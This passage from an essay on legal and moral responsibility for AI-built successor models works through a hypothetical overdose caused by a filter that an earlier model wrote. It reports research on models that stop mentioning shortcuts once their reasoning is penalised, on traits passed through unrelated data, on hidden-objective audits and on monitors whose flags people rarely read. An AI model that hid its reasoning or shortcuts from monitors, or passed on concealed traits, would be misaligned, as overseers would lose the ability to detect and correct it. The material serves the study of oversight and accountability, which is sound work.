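Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional audits, which Claude drafted and they edited. In the first, a team has built a program that tries many training settings and promotes the best result. The team's leader explains the design well and says that the program excludes unfinished runs from the ranking. An auditor asks to see where this happens and finds that the code instead gives those runs a middling score on whatever they did not complete. No one can say whether an unfinished run has ever won, so the team fails. In the second audit, an engineer has mishandled an odd test result but can explain what happened and what remains unknown. The engineer's team passes because the audit tests understanding, not judgement.

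The engineer in the data-filter case would probably fail the audit. Asked what the filter removes, the engineer would repeat the summary, and asking to see the rule in the code would reveal the part about numbers and abbreviations. Model B's release would then have to wait. But an engineer who had read the code and knew the rule, but never thought of dosing tables, might well pass, and the patient would still receive the overdose. The audit helps prevent carelessness, but it does much less in the version of the case where everyone was careful.

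The auditors would also have to pick this filter. If a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With *f* at 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance, but with *f* at 5% the same chance takes 90. That few audits would be a practical way to discover that a company is losing its understanding of its own work, but would be unlikely to find a particular fault. At a company with 3,000 contributions a quarter, 17 random audits would have about a 0.6% chance of including the filter. Bodkin and colleagues hope that the prospect of an audit will make people check more, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable did so.

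At the lowest tier, Bodkin and colleagues ask no one to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because the whole field lacks that knowledge. This is fair to the engineer, but it means a team could pass every audit without knowing what its filter would do to the next model. Such a team would not meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition.

No leading AI company has tried these audits. A pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months and the company's staff around 150 hours, not counting the time needed to give the auditors access. A large developer could spare that time. Accepting a failed audit would be harder if it delayed a release while competitors carried on, so Bodkin and colleagues want governments to make the audits compulsory eventually. Hadfield was also one of the four experts who advised California on its November recommendations.

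### When a signature attracts the blame

Records and audits put names next to decisions, which could make it easier to find a scapegoat. Bodkin and colleagues mention the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

Under their safeguards, the team answers as a group, no one is expected to explain what nobody in the field understands, and a failed audit must not lead to punishment or a bad performance review. These rules bind at most the company, so the patient's lawyers could still ask a court for the audit report and read out the engineer's answers. If engineers expected that, they might say as little as possible, which would make the audit less useful for finding out what they understood.

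An approval form with only the engineer's name would be worse, because it makes the injury look like one person's mistake. The fuller entry also names the manager who let engineers rely on summaries, and it could include how many filters the engineer had to approve that day and who set that number.

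## Whether a fault in a successor can be traced to its source

A complete lineage record for model B might list thousands of changes, but it would not show which of them led to the wrong dose. If investigators can usually work that out, fault-based liability can deal with AI-built models much as it deals with other products. If they usually can't, injured people will often lose their claims even when a developer was careless, and rules that do not depend on fault look much better.

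The positions differ in how much tracing they need:

| Claim | What someone has to show |
|---|---|
| The engineer is to blame for the injury | The wrong dose came from the missing tables, and a careful engineer would have refused the filter that removed them |
| The developer was negligent | The wrong dose came from a careless step by someone on the developer's staff |
| The developer must answer for taking a risk | The developer chose to delegate the work |
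| Model B was defective under EU law | The injury came from a defect in model B, whatever caused the defect |
| A compensation fund should pay | The injury came from a product the fund covers |

Only the claims about the engineer's blame and the developer's negligence require anyone to work backwards through model B's training.

### When several causes are each enough

The but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without a given act, fails when several causes would each have been enough, as with the two filters that removed the dosing tables. The NESS condition handles that case but gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, express the answer as a number.

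Their main example is an election that a candidate wins 11–0. Changing one vote would make no difference, so no single vote passes the but-for test. But any one of the votes would have decided the election if five of the others had gone to the opponent. They define an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the fewest other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. An event that is not a cause scores 0. Each vote scores 1/6 in the 11–0 election. If the candidate had won 6–5, each winning vote would have scored 1.

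Suppose three datasets contain the same false dosing rule, and model B would have learned it from any one of them. Cleaning only one dataset would then have changed nothing. The outcome depends on each dataset only if the other two are clean, so *k* is 2 and each dataset scores 1/3.

Now suppose there was only one bad dataset, and three reviewers missed the fault. The patient would have been unharmed if any one of them had caught it, so *k* is 0 and each failed review scores 1.

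In the data-filter case, model A's choice of rule, the engineer's approval and the AI reviewer's pass each score 1, because a different result at any of these steps would have kept the tables in the data. These scores add up to 3, so they are not shares of the blame, and a California jury that had to divide fault into percentages could not use them directly.

The order of events can also matter. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. Suzy's throw scores 1/2 and Billy's scores 0. If the developer had run two filters one after the other, and both would have removed the dosing tables, the first filter would score 1/2 and the second would score 0, because the tables would never have reached it.

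The degree of responsibility does not account for what people knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew before acting. For example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

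If the engineer thought that one approval in a thousand would cause an injury like the patient's, the engineer's degree of blame would be 1/1,000. If a reasonable engineer would have known that the true figure was one in fifty, a court might prefer 1/50. Chockler and Halpern suggest that what someone should have known may matter more in law than what they did know.

Neither number reflects duty or fault. A colleague on another team who could have blocked the filter, but had no reason to look at it, would also have a degree of responsibility of 1. A reviewer who checked carefully and missed the problem would score the same as one who did not check.

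People's judgements seem to follow the formula to some extent. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado with a game in which groups counted triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how responsible participants thought each group member was better than either a simple but-for test or a measure of how far off each member's count was. If jurors think the same way, three careless suppliers of contaminated data might each seem less responsible than a single supplier who was just as careless.

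People also tend to pick out unusual events as causes. Halpern (2014) reviews a version of the theory that allows for this in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. If every engineer in the industry approved filters based on summaries, the approval would look normal, and model A's odd rule would stand out as the cause.

The score also depends on how an investigator divides the events. Suppose 1,000 pages give only the healthy adult's dose, and any 100 of them would have taught model B to give that dose to everyone. An investigator would have to remove 900 others before any one page mattered, so each page scores 1/901. But the decision to include the whole collection scores 1. Pages can't be morally or legally responsible, so tracing the decision is usually more useful.

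If three contaminated datasets can each cause a fault on their own, removing one at a time and retraining the model would make each look harmless, because the other two would still produce the fault. Training on each one alone would expose all three. But if the fault requires two datasets together, training on either alone would not produce it, while removing either would make it disappear. An investigator who did not know which kind of fault to expect might have to try every combination, which takes eight training runs for three datasets and 1,024 for ten.

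### Faults that developers have traced

Developers sometimes find the source of a fault, even when it has spread through several models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. These mentions became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and the company found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

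The company then used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality had favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked. The habit also appeared without that personality, and the company thinks it spread partly because developers reused model-written answers as training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it picked up the habit, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

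This is good evidence that a developer can trace a fault across generations, but this fault was easy to trace. A program can count goblins, many users saw them, and OpenAI had all the data. A wrong dose for patients with kidney disease might appear in one answer in a million, and no one would be counting those errors. OpenAI also traced the habit to a reward without naming anyone who had designed or approved it. That might be enough for a claim against the company, but it would not show which person, if any, was to blame.

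Google has described tracing the effect of a training error with something close to a but-for test. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the company accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The safety report, *Google's Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

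In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the original run. The passage that Cheng quotes does not explain how the error arose, so the fault can be traced to a mistake in training but not to a person or a decision. A second run for comparison also costs much less for a small model than for a large one.

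Sometimes a developer finds a mistake but cannot tell what harm it did. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes such an error at Anthropic. The error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning, to the reward calculation in about 8% of training episodes. It had also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, without anyone noticing.

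The post argues that someone who inspected 100 random examples would probably have noticed the error. If each example had an 8% chance of showing it, the sample had a more than 99.9% chance of including it at least once. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same inspection would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding it. The post speculates that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was directly responsible for checking all of them, which would be another case of the problem of many hands.

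One commenter doubted that the larger error had any effect, because it was confined to areas such as office tasks, where the reward should depend only on whether the model completed the task. Another replied that a grading model could easily have penalised a stated plan to cheat. The post also warns that later models could partly inherit the damage if developers train them on reasoning from the affected models. If one of those later models injured someone, the claimant could point to a known mistake but might still be unable to prove that the mistake caused the injury.

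### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The people investigating the goblin case could search the training data for the word "goblin". In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model passes on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

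1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls.
2. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They train a "student" on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never receives the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the owl. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, the researchers trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. How often a student named the cat depended on how they trained it. One student learned through a very small adapter, an add-on that changes the model in only a few ways, and named the cat 87% of the time. Another learned through full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's internal values, and named the cat only 3% of the time.

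Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, call the effect fragile. They found that it disappeared when they used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, the adapter method, and that it depended on the instructions before each question. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training. Without those instructions, it mentioned wolves in 12.9% of its answers, not far above the 8.9% for a model without that training.

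Nief and colleagues also reported that the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters. Feng and colleagues found that this result came from using the same training speed for every size. When they tuned the speed for each size, the smallest adapters passed on the trait best. They also found that more data strengthened the effect, although full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than a small adapter. Developers have enormous amounts of model-written data, so I would not rely on the effect's fragility to keep traits from spreading.

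Sharing a base model matters more. Cloud and colleagues held that the number-list effect requires it, and Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction. This shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces, and a student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires nearly the same shift. Other models represent owls differently, so training them on the same numbers does not make them favour owls. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from a teacher while it was producing the data, the student acquired almost none of the trait.

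But using a different base model does not guarantee safety. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between base models. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told one of Alibaba's Qwen models that it was a different AI model. They then removed all mention of the false name from its answers and trained Google's Gemma on them. They tried five false identities, and each time Gemma came to favour the one Qwen had been given. Preferences for animals and plants transferred more weakly.

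In the data-filter case, model A removed text rather than writing it, but this could in principle also transmit a trait. In a method called logit-linear selection, the teacher only helps to choose from existing pairs of answers, each with one preferred and one rejected. Researchers instruct the teacher to hold a bias, measure how much this increases its tendency to favour the preferred answer, and keep the pairs with the largest increase. In some of Feng and colleagues' tests, students trained on those pairs acquired the bias. Because the method selects data in order to transmit the bias, these results don't show that an ordinary filter would have the same effect.

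It is also unclear how often inspection can find such a bias. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that a team led by Draganov passed biases between model families through ordinary, concise answers, and that none of the team's defences could reliably detect the biases in the data. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found subtle traces that people and AI judges could often identify by reading the answers. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

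An investigator who can't find the trait in the data may still find it in the models. Blank and colleagues compared the shift in each student with the shift in its teacher and found a close match, whereas students trained on neutral data showed almost none. An investigator could make the same comparison to check whether model A had passed on a trait, but they would need access to the internals of both models and would have to guess which trait to look for.

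A lineage record would help here even if no one could identify the pages that carried the trait, because it would show which datasets model A had produced or selected. If one company made both models, the record might be enough to trace the fault to the company, but not to blame the engineer, who could have read every page without seeing anything wrong.

### Finding the faulty step in a team of agents

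When many agents work on a filter, investigators also have to find out which one went wrong, a task researchers call failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, introduced Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each of 184 failures, people marked the agent responsible and the step that decided the outcome, and explained what went wrong. The researchers then asked AI models to identify the same agent and step from the logs.

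The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. Those scores are for the models of early 2025, and today's models are much better at long technical tasks, so the scores are weak evidence of what is possible now. The gap between them still matters because a court may be able to hold a company liable for its own agents without knowing which agent made the mistake, but it probably needs to know the step to decide whether a reviewer should have caught it.

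The labels in Who&When depend on people's judgement of what went wrong, so they could be mistaken. A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids this problem because its makers caused the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the dataset's makers planted one error in each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed because of it. This left 12,326 failures of 18 kinds, including mistakes in planning, checking and coordination.

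Each planted error passes the but-for test and scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, so the dataset leaves out failures like the one with three contaminated datasets. A tool could do very well on this dataset and still be useless when each of several causes is enough to produce the failure. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of this research, distinguishes failures at a single point from those that spread through a chain of steps and those with several causes. The data-filter case has elements of the last two.

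The agents in these datasets also fail at the task they are working on, so the log contains both the mistake and the failure. Model A's log would show a filter that worked as intended and passed its review. The failure came much later, in another model at a hospital, so a tool that read only the agents' logs would not find it.

### Tracing an answer to training data

Training-data attribution covers the step missing from the agents' logs by trying to identify the training documents that most affected a model's answer. The direct method applies the but-for test again: remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for millions of documents would take too much computation. Researchers instead estimate the effect of retraining from how each document shifts the model's internal values, or they search for documents that resemble the answer.

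To test such a method, researchers need cases where they already know the source. *DataDignity* (2026) describes a test that uses invented articles. Researchers trained nine open models, with roughly one to eight billion parameters each, on the articles for three full passes. They then asked the models questions about the articles and tested whether a scoring program could identify the articles behind the answers. They compared the program with eleven search methods, including one that measures how many words the answer and the article share. They also reworded the questions to make the match less obvious.

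The investigators in the data-filter case would have a harder job. Each invented article is the only source for its facts, and the models saw it three times near the end of their training. Model B learned about drug doses from millions of pages that partly repeat one another, so removing any one of them would probably make no difference, just as changing one vote would not change the result of the 11–0 election.

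The wrong dose was also caused by pages missing from the training data. An attribution tool can only rank documents that model B trained on, so it would probably return pages that give the dose for a healthy adult. Those pages are accurate, and someone who looked only at them might conclude that nothing was wrong with the data. To find the cause, an investigator would have to ask what was missing and then search the discarded pages, if the developer had kept them.

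The investigator could then train a copy of model B on the missing tables and ask it about the patient again. If the copy gave the right dose, the tables probably mattered. The developer could object that a short burst of training on dosing tables affects a model far more than a few tables scattered among 90 million pages. A fairer test would be to put the tables back where they were and repeat the whole training run, perhaps with a smaller model, but the developer could then object that the smaller model might not learn in the same way.

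*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues for using these methods to choose training data and says they offer explanations that other tools don't. It adds that the examples that most influenced a model are not necessarily the ones to show it next. The developer mainly wants to improve the next model, so it may have little reason to pay for a full explanation of the last one. The patient's lawyers need that explanation but don't have the data or computing power to produce it.

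### A test with planted faults

The experiments so far cover separate parts of the path from a design choice to an injury. Who&When Pro plants errors in the work of agents, and DataDignity plants documents in training data. Testing whether investigators could trace a fault along the whole path would require planting one in an older model's work, training a successor, and asking people who did not know about the planted fault to find the source.

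*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the closest precedent. One team at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, which is roughly the position of an injured patient before a lawsuit.

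A test for successors could work like this:

1. One team takes a complete training process in which agents do much of the work, and plants faults in some runs but not in others. The faults include a filter that removes something important, a grader that rewards the wrong answers, and a trait passed on through unrelated data.
2. In some runs, the team plants two or three faults that would each be enough.
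3. The company trains a successor in each run and, in a few runs, uses that successor to help build another.
4. Investigators receive an example of the harmful behaviour, the records and the models. They have to name the step where the fault entered, and the decision that let it through, or report that the training contained no fault that explains the behaviour.
5. The organisers count correct answers and false accusations, and record how long each investigation took and how much computing power it used.

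The runs without a planted fault matter because any large model gives some bad answers, and an investigator who expects to find a cause will usually find one. If a run had 50 recorded changes, one of them the planted fault, a random guess would be right 2% of the time.

Different groups of investigators should try to trace the same faults. One group could have everything the developer has, another only what a court would be likely to make the developer disclose, and a third only the finished model. If the group with court-ordered evidence found the step that caused the fault in most cases and rarely accused anyone wrongly, patients could reasonably be expected to prove negligence. If only the group with full access could do this, patients' chances would depend on fuller disclosure or on legal presumptions in place of proof. If even that group usually failed, requiring proof of fault would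 mostly protect developers, and the case for strict liability would be much stronger.

Training dozens of models as large as today's best would cost far too much, so most of the runs would have to use small models. A company could check a few results on a larger model that customers can't use. It would also have to repeat the test periodically, because the models that introduce the faults and the tools for tracing them are both changing quickly.

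## Whether the people who approve AI-built work control it

If investigators traced the wrong dose to the filter, they would still have to decide how much the engineer's approval mattered. The view that delegators remain responsible is most convincing if the people who approve a model's work could have understood and stopped it. The engineer could have stopped the filter by refusing to approve it, but knew only what was in the summary.

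The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. A manager who knows little about the options usually accepts a subordinate's proposal, so the subordinate controls the decision even though the manager signs off on it. Pistillo and colleagues cite this work because AI agents now prepare many of the options that people at AI companies approve.

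### How much people read

Automated monitors at Anthropic read transcripts, the records of what agents do, and flag any that look harmful. Pistillo and colleagues combine figures from two of the company's reports to estimate how many transcripts people see. The monitors flag about 100,000 a week, which is one or two in every thousand. The weekly total is therefore between

100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million and 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million.

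People read about 50 of the transcripts, which is one in 2,000 of those the monitors flag and between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts.

These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the monitors read far more than people do. AI systems filter and summarise the flags before people see them, so the 50 are not a random sample and should include the most worrying cases if the filtering works. Anthropic says it has not extensively tested the summarising or the human review. The count also covers only dedicated safety review, so it leaves out engineers who read their own agents' work as part of their job and would not include the engineer's approval of the filter.

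OpenAI's figures from March 2026 imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 runs of its internal coding agents went to a person for review. This is a larger share than Anthropic's, but the companies count different things. OpenAI monitors most, but not all, of the settings in which it uses its frontier models, and it lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

People could not read everything AI agents write. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids, which OpenAI solved by running about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. One person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work to read what the agents wrote. No one had to, because a computer could check the finished proof. But no program can similarly check that a filter has kept every page a future patient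 might need.

People also need time to act on what they notice. When OpenAI's agent reached the outside chatbot, someone was looking into the problem within 18 minutes, but almost 90% of the delay in stopping the run came after that. Such delays matter less for a data filter, because weeks or months may pass between its approval and the new model's release. The developer had plenty of time to withdraw the filter, but no one knew of a reason to withdraw it.

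### Whether reviewers can keep up

The leading companies keep their code private, so Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in public AI projects. They studied 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written changes, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter included between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes.

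Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes in which the researchers found no trace of AI use, much as in 2024. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The biggest difference was for 42 accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk. People reviewed about half of such accounts' changes in early 2024 but less than 30% later, or about 40% counting only projects that were active throughout.

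By June 2026, the number of comments reviewers wrote per line of code had also fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with traces of AI, and to 46% for other changes.

The drop in comments per line may only mean that reviewers are spreading the same effort over more code. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's output of code rose to 2.83 times what it had been. If reviewers had written as many comments as before, the number per line would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. This comparison is rough, because the output figure is a median and the comment figure pools all changes.

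Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention, since a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may not leave one. Still, we would expect this pattern if people were keeping their formal authority but losing real authority, because they would go on approving most changes while looking less closely at each one.

Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic has reported that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A claimant could cite that admission in court, along with the companies' other published warnings.

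*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Most of the developers never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked. They focused on planning the work beforehand and checking it afterwards.

The developers found checking the code hard because they had not written it. One spent a long time trying to change a font size. When an agent corrected a mistake, they felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else. Many took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests. The engineer in the data-filter case took a similar shortcut by trusting the summary.

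But one developer read and approved every line of code in any serious software, because colleagues depended on someone knowing exactly how it worked. Close review was therefore possible, at least in the summer of 2025, when the interviews took place and developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Reviewing the work of an agent that runs for days would be much harder.

The interviews also suggest that people may have more control before the work starts than when they approve it. In the data-filter case, whoever wrote the instruction may have had more real authority than the engineer, because they could have told model A to keep every page about drug doses. But they would have had to think of dosing tables in advance, and the developers said they often couldn't tell which details an agent would need.

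Relying on agents may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, and randomly chose which of them could use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did not work significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for the others. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI use impaired the participants' understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code.

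The result may not apply to senior engineers, because learning a new library is different from reviewing work in a field one knows well. But senior engineers start as junior ones, so a company whose new staff delegate most of their coding may eventually have few people who could spot a bad filter, even with plenty of time.

### When people adopt the agent's choices

Experts who hand work to an agent usually assume that they still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 professional analysts. Each spent about an hour working with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advice programme had raised the farms' productivity and recommend whether to extend or end the programme.

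The analysts had to make several choices with more than one reasonable answer. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) explains that one was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. They also had to decide which statistical method to use, which farms to include and whether to give large farms more weight. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) notes that each choice could change the estimate by several percentage points. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of only 3% to 4%, so these choices could easily determine the recommendation.

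For each choice, the researchers tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would favour, and did not tell the analysts. The agent had to argue honestly and give way if the data clearly supported the other option.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have done so about 50% of the time. To see what this implies, suppose that the agent settled a share *s* of the choices, and that the analysts made the rest on their own and agreed with it half the time by luck. Then

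*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.86,

which gives *s* = 0.72. On this simple model, the agent settled nearly three quarters of the choices. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% of them switched. Experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference.

Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. If an investigator asked the engineer why the filter had seemed acceptable, the engineer might therefore repeat model A's reasons, sincerely believing them to be their own. Comprehension audits could have the same problem, because someone can fully understand an argument they took from the agent.

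The trial has weaknesses. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The coin toss for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. No real farms depended on the result, so the analysts may have been less careful than they would be at work.

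Both options in the trial were always defensible, so following the agent was never a mistake. An analyst with no strong view about crop yields loses little by accepting a colleague's suggestion. The trial is good evidence about who made the choices, but it did not test whether people would catch a bad one.

The trial's only evidence about mistakes favours using agents. Eleven other analysts chose to work without AI. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 55% of their analyses, against 6% of those done with AI, and median times of 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. This evidence is weak because the analysts chose their own group and 55% of eleven is only six people. But a company could reasonably argue that a person working with an agent does better work than a person alone, even if the agent makes most of the choices. Patients would benefit from the better work. It would still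 be unfair to blame the person as if they had made those choices themselves.

The researchers also warn that if many teams use the same model, the teams may all lean toward the same answer and appear to have reached it independently. Suppose five engineers each asked model A whether its summaries were reliable enough to use for approvals. Their five opinions might be worth little more than one. The people who trained model A would then have more influence over the approval rule than any of the five engineers. The researchers suggest that agents should argue for both options or ask for the user's view first. At an AI company, whoever sets up the agents would decide whether they do this, not the engineers who approve the agents' work.

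### The moral crumple zone

The engineer could easily end up in what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the moral crumple zone, where the nearest human takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The plant's operators took much of the blame, although a light on the control panel had led them to believe an open valve was closed.

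The person in the crumple zone, who takes the blame when an automated system fails, may share the fault with the company that runs it. In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had assigned one person to monitor the car, and prosecutors said this safety driver had been streaming a television show. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Federal investigators found that the driver's inattention was the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

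The engineer in the data-filter case is in a similar position, because the developer's rules made it normal not to open the discarded pages.

Experiments on blame partly support Elish. Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about invented crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. Model A and the engineer both made mistakes, so the engineer might receive more than a fair share of the blame.

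Liu and Du (2022) seem to have found the opposite. Their participants judged a crash more harshly if the automation had caused it than if the human driver had, and put more blame on the automation and its creators. The two results are compatible if people readily blame a machine that fails on its own, but blame it less when someone is there to catch the failure. A company could then deflect some blame by adding even a useless human approval step.

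Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than a thousand American adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, which was not a significant difference. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it, 73% sided with the patient. The AI reviewer's approval would therefore probably give the engineer little protection. But if a monitor had flagged the filter and the engineer had dismissed the warning, jurors might be much harsher, even if the engineer received hundreds of such warnings a week and nearly all were false alarms.

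None of these experiments varied who had designed the machine. Researchers could tell some participants that a person had written the filter's rule and others that an older model had. The second group might put more blame on the engineer, as the nearest person still involved, or on the company, for choosing to use a rule that no person had written.

### Excusing the engineer and blaming the company

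An engineer who had to approve 200 filters in an eight-hour day would have 2.4 minutes for each, which is not enough to read a useful sample of the discarded pages. An engineer with only three filters to approve would have little excuse for skipping that check.

Much of what excuses the engineer counts against the developer, because the developer decides how many reviewers to employ, what the approval screen shows and whether agents must wait for an answer. It also knows more than any one engineer about how the system works overall. If it knows that reviewers barely look at what they approve, it can hardly argue that their approval was a reasonable safeguard.

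The blame does not transfer automatically, however. The developer could reply that it relied mainly on automated monitors and tests, and expected people to deal only with the exceptions. This could be a good defence if the developer had measured how well those safeguards worked and found that more human reading would add little. It is less convincing in the data-filter case, because monitors of the kind Anthropic and OpenAI describe look mainly for misbehaviour, and model A made an honest mistake. That left the AI reviewer, the engineer and the tests of model B to catch it, and none of them was set up to do so.

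A developer cannot easily assure hospitals that a person approves every change to the training data and later tell a court that no person could have noticed the fault. If no person could have noticed it, that approval should not have reassured anyone.

The developer also keeps the control over risk that Himmelreich describes, even when its review is weak. It could have slowed model A down, hired more reviewers or had people prepare the medical data.

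### What evidence would decide it

Approval rates alone are weak evidence of whether engineers catch faulty work. If 1% of filters are faulty and engineers approve 99%, they may be rejecting all the faulty ones or only good ones. The tests that Pistillo and colleagues propose, which plant faults for human reviewers to find, would distinguish these cases.

A better experiment would also vary the reviewers' working conditions. Some would see only a summary, while others would also see the code and a sample of the discarded pages. Some would have two minutes, and others half an hour.

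| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch most faults with only a summary and two minutes | A reviewer who misses one was probably careless |
| Reviewers catch most faults only with the code, a sample of pages and enough time | The company is mostly to blame if it did not provide them |
| Reviewers miss most faults under all conditions | Approval gives people little control, so the question is whether the company should have delegated the work |

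Whether approving AI-built work gives people control over it probably depends on the kind of work. They may be good at spotting a faulty rule in a short program but bad at predicting what a model will learn from 78 million pages.

Researchers could also repeat the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues with one good option and one bad one. The agent would sincerely recommend a flawed rule, such as penalising pages full of numbers, to engineers doing their ordinary work. If most engineers rejected it, the 86% result would look more like sensible deference on low-stakes questions. If most accepted it, their approval would be a poor safeguard. Some of the engineers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, to test whether this simple change would give them more control.
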